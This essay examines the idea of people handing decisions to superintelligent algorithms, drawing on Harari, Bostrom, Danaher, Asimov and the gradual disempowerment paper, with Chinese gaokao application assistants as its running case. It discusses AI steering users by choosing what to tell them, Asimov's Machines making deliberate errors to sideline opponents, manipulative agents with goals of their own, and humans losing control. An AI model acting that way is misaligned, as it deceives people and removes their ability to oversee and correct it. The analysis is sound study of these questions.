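# Handing decisions to superintelligent algorithms, and what it would mean for free will and liberal democracy

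## What it means to hand decisions to a machine

The handover of decisions to algorithms is a scenario in political philosophy and in writing about the future of technology in which people come to trust highly intelligent machines more than their own judgement, and let the machines make their decisions, from purchases and careers to marriages and votes. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the scenario famous in *Homo Deus*, which argues that authority will pass from human beings to algorithms. Here, an algorithm means a set of step-by-step instructions that a computer carries out to turn inputs into an output, including rules that a system has worked out for itself from large amounts of data. "Handover" covers everything from taking a machine's advice to giving it standing authority, and people who argue about the scenario often have different parts of that range in mind.

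### One choice at four degrees

Choosing a degree course is a good test case, because millions of people already use AI for it. In China, 12.9 million people registered for the 2026 gaokao, the national college entrance exam, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). They then have to choose universities and subjects. Several internet companies offer assistants that take a student's score, provincial ranking, subject combination and preferences and return a list of recommendations. He Huifeng (2026) reported in *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* that teachers, relatives and paid consultants used to do this job.

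*AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026) cites survey figures from iiMedia Research showing that 78.4% of candidates used AI to search for universities or draw up an application plan, and that more than 60% of parents treated its recommendations as a key reference. The same firm expected such tools to have over 92 million users in 2026. That is about seven times the number of candidates, so it presumably includes parents, younger pupils and people with several accounts. The percentages also deserve some caution.

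Now take one student and vary how much she hands over.

At the lowest degree, *advice*, she asks a system which courses would suit her. Nothing happens until she fills in the form herself.

The suggestion can also become the *default*. The form opens with the system's ranking already filled in. She can change any line, and she still has to submit the form, but if she is tired or unsure, the machine's choice goes in.

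With a *veto*, the system files the application and tells her. She has, say, a week to withdraw it, and her silence now counts as consent.

With *standing authority*, the student, her parents or a ministry authorises the system once. It then picks her course, enrols her, and moves her to a different course in the second year if it judges from her marks that she should switch, without asking her to approve any of these choices. She may or may not be able to cancel the whole arrangement.

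The Chinese assistants give advice, though they come closer to setting a default when they generate a complete application plan. Even then, they have effects that no single student would notice. Education experts in CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026) warned of ill-informed choices and a surge in similar applications. A course that suits one student with a given score is no longer a safe choice once a popular tool has recommended it to thousands of others with the same score.

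The scale measures who has the power to do what, not how they use it. Two more terms help describe that use. Delegation means letting another decide or act for you while keeping the power to take the decision back. Deference means adopting another's judgement in place of your own. A student who copies the recommended list into the form without thinking defers completely, although formally she has only taken advice. A student who lets a system file her application, then reads it, disagrees and withdraws it, has delegated without deferring. Wang Yuxin, a final-year pupil in Tianjin whom Xinhua interviewed, uses AI to go over her mistakes, but goes back to her textbooks and teachers' explanations when its steps look wrong. She is taking advice in the ordinary sense. We would need evidence to know how many people behave like her, and for how long.

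### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew similar distinctions in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), but based them on the machine's design, whereas the scale above is based on the person's decision. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes his types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly towards very long-range goals. Even an AI that did an ordinary office job without supervision would be a sovereign by this definition.

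Advice and defaults both come from an oracle, since a default is the oracle's answer already filled in on the form. The veto corresponds roughly to a genie, which carries out the student's command, "get me onto a good course", and then stops. Bostrom also considered a genie that previews the likely outcome and asks for confirmation before it acts. That would be closer to the default, because the system would need her approval, whereas a veto only lets her block its choice. A system with standing authority is a sovereign over her education.

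John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) uses terms from the debate about military drones to describe human control over algorithms in government. A human is "in the loop" if the system acts only on a human command, "on the loop" if it acts by itself while a human watches and can override it, and "out of the loop" if no human can override it.

| Degree | What the system does | If the student does nothing | Bostrom's type | Human's place |
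|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Lists courses | No application goes in | Oracle | In the loop |
| Default | Fills in the form for her to submit | No application goes in, but a form she submits unread carries the machine's choice | Oracle | In the loop |
| Veto | Files the application and tells her | The application stands | Genie | On the loop |
| Standing authority | Chooses, enrols her and later transfers her | Everything goes ahead | Sovereign | Out of the loop |

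The fit is loose, and Bostrom thought the boundaries between his types were thin. An oracle can write step-by-step instructions for anything a genie would have done. A genie that predicts commands well enough hardly needs to wait for them. A veto is useful only if the system obeys it. For Bostrom, the types differ mainly in the precautions they allow. Engineers can isolate an oracle from the world, but not a sovereign. Even an oracle could steer its users by selecting what to tell them. So a student who only asks for advice keeps her formal power to decide, but a clever enough adviser might leave her with little real control.

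### Intelligence, consciousness and the citizen's choice

Harari's machines are highly intelligent but not conscious, and his scenario depends on that distinction. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals. Consciousness is having experiences, such as pain or the taste of coffee. A chess program can beat its programmer even though, as far as anyone can tell, it has no feelings about winning. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and it doesn't have to feel anything to meet that definition. The student's adviser could therefore be far better than any human at predicting which course she will enjoy, even if it has never experienced enjoyment.

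In a liberal democracy, elected representatives govern within limits set by individual rights, and their authority rests on the choices of equal citizens. If citizens let a machine choose for them, it becomes unclear what that authority rests on. Free will is the control over one's choices that makes them one's own, though philosophers dispute what it requires. Autonomy means governing one's life by values and reasons one accepts as one's own, and a person can have free will without autonomy. The student may freely sign over her education, but her autonomy afterwards will depend on whether the system acts on values she would accept if she examined them. Whether she examines them depends partly on her and partly on whether she could understand what she found.

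### From the governing machine to algocracy

The idea of handing decisions to a machine is almost as old as the electronic computer. On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* reviewed *Cybernetics*, a book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener on control and communication in animals and machines. The book had come out only a few weeks earlier (Triclot 2010, *La machine à gouverner*). The reviewer, Dominique Dubarle, was a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic (Futuribles, *DUBARLE Dominique*). He asked whether the new science led towards a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine.

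Wiener quotes Dubarle's 1948 newspaper review at length in his 1950s book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Dubarle imagined a machine that would combine data on, say, production and markets with the average psychology of human beings, and work out how a situation would most probably develop. A state with such machines would be the best-informed player in every game, and could offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation. Dubarle doubted that anyone would build such a machine soon, because people react to predictions and results, which changes the rules of the game during play. His example was the Gallup poll's failure in the American election of 1948. He thought the system could be stable only if the mass of players stayed ignorant and a skilled player exploited them, or if the players had enough goodwill to hand their decisions voluntarily to one or a few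 others for the sake of stability.

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), four great Machines direct the world economy. War and unemployment are gone, and people follow the Machines because they know it is the wisest course. Then small errors appear, such as a canal falling two months behind schedule and a steel company overproducing. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects an anti-Machine society of ignoring instructions to discredit the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin thinks that can't be the explanation, because a Machine takes an executive's habit of disobeying into account and adjusts its next answer so that disobedience still produces the right result. The Machines are making the errors deliberately, to move their opponents out of positions where they could do harm. When Byerley protests that mankind has lost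 its say in its own future, Calvin replies that it never really had any.

The story is useful here because the Machines' formal place on the scale differs from their actual one. They cannot enforce anything, so formally they only give advice. In practice they hold standing authority, because everyone relies on them and no human can check them, since each was produced through ten rounds in which one artificial brain helped to calculate the next. Calvin's answer to Byerley is also worth taking seriously. If wars, climate and markets always determined most of what happened to people, a machine that decides it better has taken less from them than it seems. But her argument is easier to accept because Asimov stipulates that the Machines cannot harm humanity, a guarantee nobody has for a real system.

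Wiener wrote that the governing machine was far too crude to be frightening as a ruler in its own right. He worried instead that a person or group would use it to increase their control over everyone else. His reassurance about the machine was provisional, since it rested on a weakness in the machine that saves people "so far". A few pages later, he warned that machines that learn are in no way obliged to make the decisions their owners would have made or would accept. Anyone who passes responsibility to such a machine without knowing this, he wrote, will find that responsibility coming back "seated on the whirlwind".

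By 2016 the question concerned systems that governments already used. Danaher adopted the word "algocracy" from the sociologist A. Aneesh, for whom prices structure what people do in a market, laws do it in a bureaucracy, and algorithms do it in an algocracy. No robot seizes power in this account. A tax authority starts to use software to pick out people for audit, the software works well, and officials come to rely on it. The argument is short:

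1. Legitimate public decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces how far people can do either.
3. So that reliance threatens legitimacy, meaning the right to rule as distinct from the ability to rule well.

An Amazon warehouse illustrates the second step. Software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated goods lie side by side. The workers know what the system is for but can't find anything without it. Danaher grants that designers could in principle make public systems easier to understand, but trade secrets and official secrecy stand in the way, people often can't tell why a program that learns its own rules gave an answer, and each new program runs on top of many others.

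The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Someone who judges a procedure only by its results will reject that premise, and will point out that few citizens understand the tax code either. Danaher replies that people who live under coercive rules must be able to scrutinise the factors behind a decision, and that knowing its general purpose isn't enough. He concedes that algorithms already predict better than human experts in some fields, and that a well-built one might be less prejudiced than an official. The argument covers public, coercive decisions. Unlike the subject of a tax audit, a student who lets a program choose her course has at least agreed to it.

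### The state of AI in 2026

None of these writers had systems like today's to examine. The tool that Wang Yuxin was using in June 2026 could take a photo of her wrong answers, explain what she had missed, point out common traps and write similar questions for practice. She told Xinhua that some of its steps were wrong on less common physics questions and that its answers on reading appreciation could be formulaic. One pupil's experience with one tool is weak evidence of what the strongest models can do. Xinhua cites media reports that more than 10 million people used the internet company Baidu's application assistant on 25 June 2025. Zhang reported that by June 2026 China's Ministry of Education had its own AI tool for applicants. None of these tools is superintelligent in the sense defined above, but many Chinese families already consult a machine as an ordinary part of making a large decision.

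Writers take four positions on where this leads. Harari argues that people will hand over authority because algorithms will come to know them better than they know themselves, and that liberal democracy in its present form will not survive it. Others argue that competition will force the handover, whatever people would have preferred, because any firm, state or person that keeps slower human judgement in charge will fall behind. A third group welcomes the handover, arguing that better judges make better decisions and that people are often poor judges of their own affairs. Sceptics expect people and institutions to keep authority, because people value deciding for themselves and because courts, voters and regulators want a human who can answer for the result.

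## Harari's argument that authority will pass to algorithms

According to Harari, people in medieval Europe looked to God, through the Bible or a priest, to learn who should rule or what was right. Over the last two or three centuries, he says, humanism gave that authority to human feelings and free choices, so that voters decide who governs and customers decide what counts as a good car. In Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), the transcript of a talk about the book, Harari says that authority is now shifting "back to the clouds", meaning the computing clouds run by Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

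Harari's everyday example is buying a book. A priest would have told people to read the Bible. A humanist browses a bookshop and follows her own feelings. An Amazon customer gets a recommendation from a program that has tracked her and millions of people like her, and her Kindle records which pages she reads slowly and where she stops reading. Harari thought that within five to ten years of 2017, sensors on or in the body could probably also record how each sentence affected her blood pressure. A company with all this data could also recommend what to study, whom to date and whom to vote for.

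### The argument in six steps

Harari spread the argument over *Homo Deus*, which came out in English in 2016, and over later books, essays and interviews. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Organisms, human beings included, are algorithms. *Partly empirical, partly a philosophical claim about what an algorithm is.*
2. Human beings have no free will and no single inner self. *Philosophical, though Harari presents it as a result of the life sciences.*
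3. Feelings were nonetheless the best guide anyone had to a career, a marriage or a vote. *Empirical.*
4. An outside system with enough biological knowledge, computing power and data will understand people better than they understand themselves, and will guide them better. *Empirical, except for the second "better", which needs a standard of value.*
5. People will learn from experience to trust such systems, and will lose the skill of deciding. *Empirical.*
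6. Elections and markets draw their authority from the free choices of individuals, so they will then lose their point. *Philosophical.*

### Are people algorithms?

Derek Sivers, in his notes on the book, records Harari's broad definition of an algorithm as "a methodical set of steps" for making calculations, resolving problems and reaching decisions. In passages collected in LitCharts' study guide *Yuval Noah Harari Character Analysis*, Harari compares a human being to a vending machine that produces other vending machines. The human's algorithms work through sensations, emotions and thoughts rather than gears and circuits.

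The American writer David Berlinski, who reviewed the book in Inference (2018), thinks the claim that emotions are algorithms is either false or empty. He argues that it is false if "algorithm" has its precise meaning. An engineer can move an algorithm from one machine to another, but one person can't feel the pain in another's stubbed toe. An algorithm can also exist without anyone ever running it, while an emotion exists only if someone feels it. If the word is loose enough to cover any process with steps, Berlinski sees no point in the claim.

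I think Harari can afford to lose this exchange.

Harari's argument could hold even if emotions are not algorithms, as long as the processes behind people's choices are regular enough for an outsider to model. A computer can forecast a storm, although a storm is not a program. But without the premise that people are algorithms, he could not rule out a lasting human advantage in the way *Homo Deus* does. The book reasons that calculations come out the same whatever the calculator is made of, so there is no reason to think that organic algorithms can do things that non-organic ones never will. If people are not algorithms, someone has to show, task by task, that machines can match them.

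Berlinski also doubted that computers had become more intelligent since 1950, rather than just faster, and wrote that a program able to learn across different domains was "not even in sight". That part of the review is out of date, because the study tool Wang Yuxin uses in Tianjin covers both physics and reading appreciation, though unevenly.

### The self that nobody else could see

In a passage that Torenberg quotes in *Dataism (and a new podcast, first episode w/ Marc Andreessen)*, Harari challenges three liberal assumptions with three claims that he draws from the life sciences. Liberals assume that each person has a single authentic self, that this self is completely free, and that people can therefore know things about themselves that nobody else can discover. Harari answers that a human being is an assemblage of many algorithms with no single inner voice. He argues that genes and environment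 shape these algorithms, which decide "either deterministically or randomly – but not freely". From this he infers that an external algorithm could, in theory, understand people better than they understand themselves.

Harari's denial of free will, which philosophers dispute, does very little to support his claim that authority will pass to algorithms. A process can be fully determined and still be impossible to predict in practice, as the weather is a few weeks ahead. A person could also have complete free will and be easy to predict, as when her friends know that she always returns a lost wallet. To know a person better than she knows herself, an outsider needs the right data and a good model, and only evidence can show whether anyone has them. The denial of free will matters instead to Harari's account of what elections and markets rest on.

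His account of why feelings used to be the best guide is more persuasive. Harari, in *A Future Without Free Will*, a set of excerpts from *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, points out that the Spanish Inquisition or the KGB could have spied on someone every minute of the day and still not have understood how she made up her mind. They lacked the biological knowledge and the computing power. For practical purposes, then, it was reasonable for people to say that they had free will, and liberals were right to tell them to follow their hearts. He sums up the change in a formula:

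B × C × D = AHH

Harari argues that biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to hack humans, meaning to understand and manipulate them. Because the factors are multiplied, that ability is zero if any one of them is zero. By his account, the KGB could have had plenty of data and still got nowhere. Harari expects people to supply the data themselves, for the sake of their health. In Noema's *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'*, an interview about *Homo Deus*, he predicts that most people will accept round-the-clock monitoring of their bodies if it means catching a cancer when the first cell starts to spread.

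The Chinese application assistants don't fit Harari's formula very well. They work from exam results and a few stated preferences, without wearable sensors, and families still consult them. People may start to rely on a machine long before it can "hack" them, which supports Harari's forecast but makes his claims about biology seem less essential to it.

### When is a decision better?

*Homo Deus* distinguishes an experiencing self, which lives from moment to moment, from a narrating self, which turns those moments into a story. *Week Three*, a review of the book's last part by the writer Calum Chace, quotes an example in which the two conflict. At New Year, Harari's narrating self resolves to eat less and exercise daily at the gym. Within a week, his experiencing self would rather stay at home, and asks Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, to put the television on and order a pizza. The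 example raises the question of what Cortana should do when the two selves want different things.

Even if Cortana could predict perfectly that he will enjoy the pizza tonight and be annoyed with himself in the morning, more data wouldn't settle whether it should follow his resolution or his request for pizza. Chace reports Harari's view that such an assistant will make wiser choices than we would in almost all circumstances. But calling a choice wiser requires a standard, and Harari makes one harder to find by describing the self as an imaginary story, like nations, gods and money. If he is right, it is unclear why the resolution should take priority. In the 2017 talk he appeals to regret, saying that people choose a subject or a spouse and ten years later think it was a stupid decision. But that judgement is made by the narrating self, the same self he describes as imaginary.

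An easy fix is to let the man set the standard. He could tell Cortana in January to hold him to his resolutions unless he is ill. That is ordinary delegation, and he keeps his authority as long as he can also cancel the instruction.

In another example from the book, a woman asks Google to choose between two suitors, John and Paul. Google tells her that her biochemical algorithms give looks a weight of 35 per cent, while the best studies put their impact on a relationship's long-term success at only 14 per cent, so she would be better off with John, the plainer one. Harari made up the figures for the illustration. Besides choosing the man, Google has chosen to judge by long-term success, which may or may not be what she cares about most.

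In a 2016 essay for the Financial Times, Harari used the actress Angelina Jolie as an example. A genetic test found that she had a mutation in her BRCA1 gene, and according to the statistics, women with that mutation had an 87 per cent chance of developing breast cancer. Although she felt well, she had both breasts removed, and Harari approved of her following the algorithms rather than her feelings.

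Jolie's decision is Harari's best example for the claim that outside systems can guide people better than their own feelings, because her feelings contained no information about the gene and nobody disputed that cancer was bad. It is a weak example of authority changing hands, because she used the test as advice and didn't give it standing authority over her choices. The test gave her a probability, but she still had to judge whether surgery was worth it, and another woman with the same result might reasonably have chosen frequent screening.

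Harari supports handing some decisions to algorithms. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, a 2018 interview, he says that letting computers drive would be a very good idea, since it might prevent 90 per cent of traffic accidents. He thinks it a bad idea to give algorithms the authority to decide what people study, where they live, whom they marry and whom they vote for. He doesn't quite explain why he treats these decisions differently, given that he thinks algorithms could choose better there too. A plausible reason is that everybody on the road agrees about what a good outcome is.

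### Learning to trust, forgetting how to choose

Harari's main example of how trust in algorithms grows is Google Maps. Your instinct is to turn right, but the phone directs you left. You turn right anyway and get stuck in traffic. After this happens enough times, you follow the phone, and after a few years you no longer know your way around your own city. Harari says the program doesn't have to be perfect, only better than the average human, which he thinks is not hard because people choose so badly.

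The driving example works because the driver learns within half an hour who was right and can test the algorithm again the next day. With marriage, the result takes years, there are only one or two trials, and a woman who turns Paul down never sees how life with him would have gone. People might still trust a machine about marriage because it was right about many smaller things or because everyone else trusts it. But they would then be extrapolating, so "we will learn from experience" would not accurately describe how they came to trust it.

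Harari partly concedes this. He told Noema that there is a good chance the algorithms' supreme wisdom will turn out to be "just a myth", and that people will believe in it and hand over authority voluntarily anyway. This prediction is much more robust, since it would hold even if nearly everything he says about biology were wrong. It is also more worrying, because people would be handing their decisions to algorithms that lack the wisdom people credit them with.

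Harari also argues for the same conclusion in a different way, in which people have little choice about trusting algorithms. As companies and governments get better at manipulating feelings, feelings become less reliable, and a citizen ends up like a pilot with vertigo who must ignore his senses and trust his instruments. This helps the citizen only if the algorithms belong to someone other than the manipulators.

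In Harari's account, people keep the formal right to decide. In a transcript on archive.tw, he imagines an algorithm that tells a prime minister that a financial crisis is coming and what must be done, but cannot explain why, because no human brain could analyse all the data. The prime minister is still officially in charge. Asimov's Machines ruled in much the same way, because they were right and no one could check them.

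In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay for The Atlantic, Harari (2018) considers what people would lose by handing their decisions to algorithms, even if the advice were good. He asks readers to imagine Anna Karenina asking Siri whether she should stay married to Karenin or elope with Count Vronsky. Siri might give her good advice, and Hamlet and Macbeth would have "much more comfortable lives" if a Google algorithm made their decisions. But novels, plays and religions all treat life as a drama of decision-making, and Harari worries that we have no models for making sense of a life without that drama.

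He then argues that democratic elections and free markets "might cease to make sense" as well. This step needs more support than any other in the argument. He supplied the missing premise at Talks at Google (2018), where he said the whole liberal system assumes that ultimate authority lies in individuals' free choices, as in "the voter knows best" and "the customer is always right". If that were the only justification for voting, an election in which voters followed their phones' advice would have little purpose. But people also defend elections as a way to remove bad governments or give every citizen an equal say, and both purposes remain even when a machine gives good advice.

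The Atlantic essay also makes a separate argument about elections. Harari writes that once somebody can manipulate the human heart "reliably, cheaply, and at scale", democratic politics will turn into an emotional puppet show. In this scenario, someone else controls voters' choices, while the voters, who have not handed over anything, still believe the choices are their own.

### From oracle to sovereign

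In a line that Chace quotes, Harari predicts that when the algorithms of companies like Google and Facebook know everything, these oracles "may well evolve into agents and finally into sovereigns". Bostrom also uses the terms "oracle" and "sovereign", but he uses them for different designs of machine, while Harari uses them for stages in the development of one system.

*Homo Deus* explains the stages with the navigation app Waze. As an oracle, Waze answers a question and the driver decides. If its answers are good, the natural next step is to give it a goal, such as getting home by the fastest route, and let it act as an agent without supervision, for instance by connecting it to a self-driving car. Now suppose that everyone uses Waze, and route 1 is jammed while route 2 is clear. If Waze tells all the drivers, they will all take route 2 and block it, so it has to tell only some of them.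 It is still only giving directions, but it now decides who goes where, which makes it a sovereign in Harari's sense.

The same thing could happen with university places. Education experts in China already worry about a surge in similar applications, and the obvious fix is for a popular assistant to steer some students elsewhere, which no student would have authorised. This power comes from the number of users, so a town with five rival navigation apps would be much less exposed to it. Trust alone is enough to turn an oracle into an agent. To become a sovereign, the system also needs a large share of the population as users, or some way of co-ordinating with its rivals.

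### Intelligence without consciousness, and the religion of data

In passages that LitCharts collects, Harari writes that until now only conscious beings could drive cars, diagnose diseases or play good chess. Non-conscious machines are learning to do these things better, which forces people to decide whether intelligence or consciousness matters more, a question philosophers used to debate as a pastime. He says the answer is straightforward for armies and corporations, because they must have intelligence but can do without consciousness. An army, for example, needs its targets identified, whether or not the system identifying them feels anything.

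Berlinski sees a contradiction here. If computers grow more capable and show no sign of consciousness, that suggests consciousness is not algorithmic, which would conflict with Harari's claim that every animal is an assemblage of algorithms. Harari could reply that his separation of intelligence from consciousness concerns performance, and that two systems can reach the same decision by different means, one with feelings and one without. That reply would preserve his point about armies, but it would not explain what feelings are or why they evolved, and *Homo Deus* leaves this open. Near the end, Harari asks what, if anything, the world would lose by replacing conscious intelligence with superior non-conscious algorithms.

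Dataism is Harari's name for a creed which holds that the universe consists of data flows and that the value of anything lies in its contribution to data processing. *'Homo sapiens is an obsolete algorithm'*, an extract from his book, describes how Dataists see the human species as a single data-processing system, with individual people as its chips. They see history as the improvement of that system, for example by adding processors (a large city can compute more than a village) or by making them more varied. A good Dataist connects to as many media as possible and records and shares everything. Dataists regard humans as only tools for building an "Internet-of-All-Things" that may spread across the galaxy.

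The book contrasts this with a milder creed, techno-humanism, whose followers would use technology to upgrade people and keep human will as the highest authority. Harari thinks techno-humanism is incoherent. Once people can redesign their will, he argues, they can make themselves want anything, so their will can no longer guide their decisions.

Chace was "un-persuaded" that mere data, however vast and complex, could become sovereign over the planet, let alone the universe. He thought Harari would have been on to something if he had written about consciousness instead of data, with individual minds merging into one. This is a fair objection to Harari's claims about the galaxy, but it doesn't affect his argument that authority will pass to algorithms, because in his sequence from oracle to sovereign, the algorithms gain authority and data is only their input.

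Berlinski objects that Dataism is not a theory at all, since data can be everywhere without meaning anything. He calls Harari an apostle of Dataism but admits in a footnote that Harari is careful never to call himself a believer. Harari told Noema that he was not saying that Dataism was good. In *Homo Deus*, he answers the charge that it is false by pointing out that Christianity and communism gained enormous power despite their factual mistakes. That seems right as sociology, but it means he can't use Dataism as evidence that algorithms know best.

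### Two other threats to liberalism

Harari's fear of a handover often gets mixed up with two others, partly because he puts all three in the same talks.

One fear is economic uselessness. Twentieth-century states, including dictatorships, paid for schools, hospitals and vaccinations because they needed millions of healthy soldiers and workers. The best armies now rely on drones and small numbers of professionals, and Harari told the Carnegie Council audience that most humans were already militarily useless in 2017. If the same happens in the civilian economy, a "useless class" will lose its bargaining power and its political power. The other fear is that rich people could use bioengineering and brain-computer interfaces to become more capable than everyone else, turning economic inequality into biological castes.

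People in the useless class might still make all their own decisions but find that nobody cares. Under an upgraded elite, a very small number of humans would still rule. Authority could pass to algorithms even in a rich and equal country with full employment, where every citizen has an excellent adviser. Of the three dangers, only this one arises because people are served well, which also makes it the hardest to campaign against.

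### Possibilities and predictions

Harari hedges more than his reputation suggests. He ended the 2017 talk by saying that he had outlined possibilities, "not forecasts", and that technology is never deterministic, since North and South Korea had the same electricity and did very different things with it. In *Homo Deus* he calls his predictions an attempt to discuss present-day dilemmas and an invitation to change the future. He also describes a "paradox of historical knowledge", in which knowledge that changes behaviour soon goes out of date. In 1948 Dubarle had raised much the same difficulty about the governing machine.

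Harari doesn't always keep to his hedges. The same book says that "we can nevertheless be sure about the general direction of history", and minutes after disclaiming forecasts, Harari told a questioner that he would stand behind the prediction that AI will fundamentally change the job market. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (2022) says that he good-naturedly denies having powers of divination, then answers the question with an authority that makes you wonder whether he has them.

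Berlinski has a cleverer objection, which is to ask what an invitation to change the future could amount to in a world without free will. I think Harari's position holds up here. He told Nautilus that people make choices all the time but can't choose their desires. A book can help change what people want, and so what they do, even if nobody is free in the sense he denies.

### From obedient tools to agents

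Harari's view of who would end up in control has changed. In 2017 he expected humans to stay in charge in the short term, but thought the algorithms might eventually become too sophisticated for anyone to understand, and authority would pass "even from the elite to the algorithms". His example was a bank that refuses a loan, can't explain why, and trusts its program because the program is usually right.

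A year later, in the Atlantic essay, he wrote that we should fear AI because it "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". He saw no particular reason to believe that AI would become conscious as it became more intelligent. He thought it would be a tool and a weapon for people who were already powerful. He also expected human intelligence to stay far ahead of computers in many fields for at least a few more decades.

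By 2026 Harari no longer described AI as an obedient tool. In *Yuval Noah Harari*, a July interview for El País, Jiménez Barca (2026) quotes him as saying that AI could be "a great manipulative psychopath". In an October conversation in London, published by The Nerve as *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said that AIs are "agents, not tools", because they can make decisions by themselves, whereas people decide what a nuclear reactor or a bomb does. He said that people are still in control, but that if they make the wrong decisions, their world could be in the hands of something else within a very short time. He added that there is no known case of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and that chickens don't control humans. The comparison is less decisive than it sounds because humans, unlike chickens, are designing the entity that might control them.

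The meaning of "agent" has changed since *Homo Deus*, where an agent was the middle stage, a program that pursues the goal its user gave it. The agents of 2026 may have goals that nobody gave them. A driver can learn to trust Google Maps from its record because, as far as she knows, its accurate directions don't serve a hidden goal. But a manipulative AI would also give good advice for a while. If Harari is right about what AIs have become, a long run of good recommendations is weaker evidence that an AI can be trusted than he once thought, and people who hand over their decisions because of that record are taking a larger risk.

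Harari doesn't want AI development to stop, since existing systems can do a lot of good in medicine and transport. He advises "don't race to superintelligence", and he calls the race ideological, almost religious. If he is right about the motive, developers could in principle be persuaded to stop racing. Persuading them would be much harder if they are racing because they expect to lose to whoever keeps going.

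## The argument that competition forces the handover

A haulage company can hand its pricing to an algorithm without trusting it. Suppose the managers think the software makes odd decisions, so they check each quote before it goes out. A rival stops checking and can now answer customers in two seconds, while the company's own customers have to wait for a manager. After a few months of lost orders, the managers stop checking too. The software used to advise them and now sets prices without review, although their opinion of it hasn't improved.

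On this view, people will hand decisions to AI because those who don't will lose to competitors who do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this pressure could eventually cause humanity to lose control of its own affairs. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a conspiracy among AI systems, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

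### What institutions have needed people for

Societies work tolerably well for the people who live in them partly because those people exert deliberate control, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a second reason matters more. Economies and states have never been able to run without people, so they have had to keep people reasonably fed, educated and willing. This is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an exception.

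Their example for the economy is a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it because they want to earn a living, and the customer can pay for it because somebody needs her work too. They estimate that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP and that about 60% of GDP pays for labour. A company therefore has to please people as customers and pay them as workers, whatever its owners care about. If AI does the work, the wages stop, and people with less money have less say in what gets produced. Earlier machines didn't have this effect because they took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to work out which sum to do, and AI may take over that job as well.

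Several pressures besides speed push firms to use AI. A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing. Employers also owe their staff a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, none of which they owe an AI system. If young people believe that AI will soon do a job, fewer of them train for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled humans gives firms another reason to use AI.

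States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that wanted an educated workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Police officers and soldiers could refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrew the government. An automated security force removes that check, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are productive or content. Elections might continue as before, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the current law is, and a government that ignored voters would have less to fear from them.

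The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from rentier states, which fund themselves from oil or similar income rather than by taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them to show that governments are less accountable to people they depend on less. Norway doesn't fit this pattern well. It was a settled democracy before it found oil and still is one, so institutions that developed while a state needed its people can outlast some of that need. But Norway still needs its people to pay taxes, run the hospitals and staff the police, so nobody knows how its institutions would fare if that need disappeared too.

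The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, which limited the damage they could do, because a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with their communities. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep such a creed going. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which adopt the same personality with little prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so the case only partly supports the claim.

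### Why one loss makes the next more likely

One reply is that these institutions can correct one another. If companies stop needing workers, for example, a government can tax their profits and pay everyone an income.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that such a repair would give citizens enough to live on but make them depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depended on their work for its revenue. This would shift economic leverage from citizens to the government. Companies can also influence the institutions meant to restrain them. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people would have the same motive and more money.

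In the milder of the two outcomes the paper describes, people may be richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions that matter. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Liberal democracy would be in trouble even in the milder case, and the trouble would be hard to notice because the usual measures of success, such as growth, crime rates and public services, could all be improving.

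### Two firms and a trap

An example with invented numbers shows how competition could bring about a result that nobody wants. Two firms sell the same service, and each must decide whether to keep people in charge or delegate its decisions to an AI system. If both keep people in charge, each earns 3. If only one delegates, it becomes faster and takes customers from the other, so it earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both delegate, neither is faster, and they split the customers as before. But both must now pay for the system and for mistakes that their staff used to catch, so each earns 2.

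| | Firm B keeps people in charge | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps people in charge** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **Firm A delegates** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If firm B keeps people in charge, firm A earns 4 by delegating and 3 by not delegating. If B delegates, A earns 2 by delegating and 1 by not delegating. A therefore earns more by delegating, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both delegate and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if neither had delegated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm has made a mistake, so explaining the table to their directors would not change their choices.

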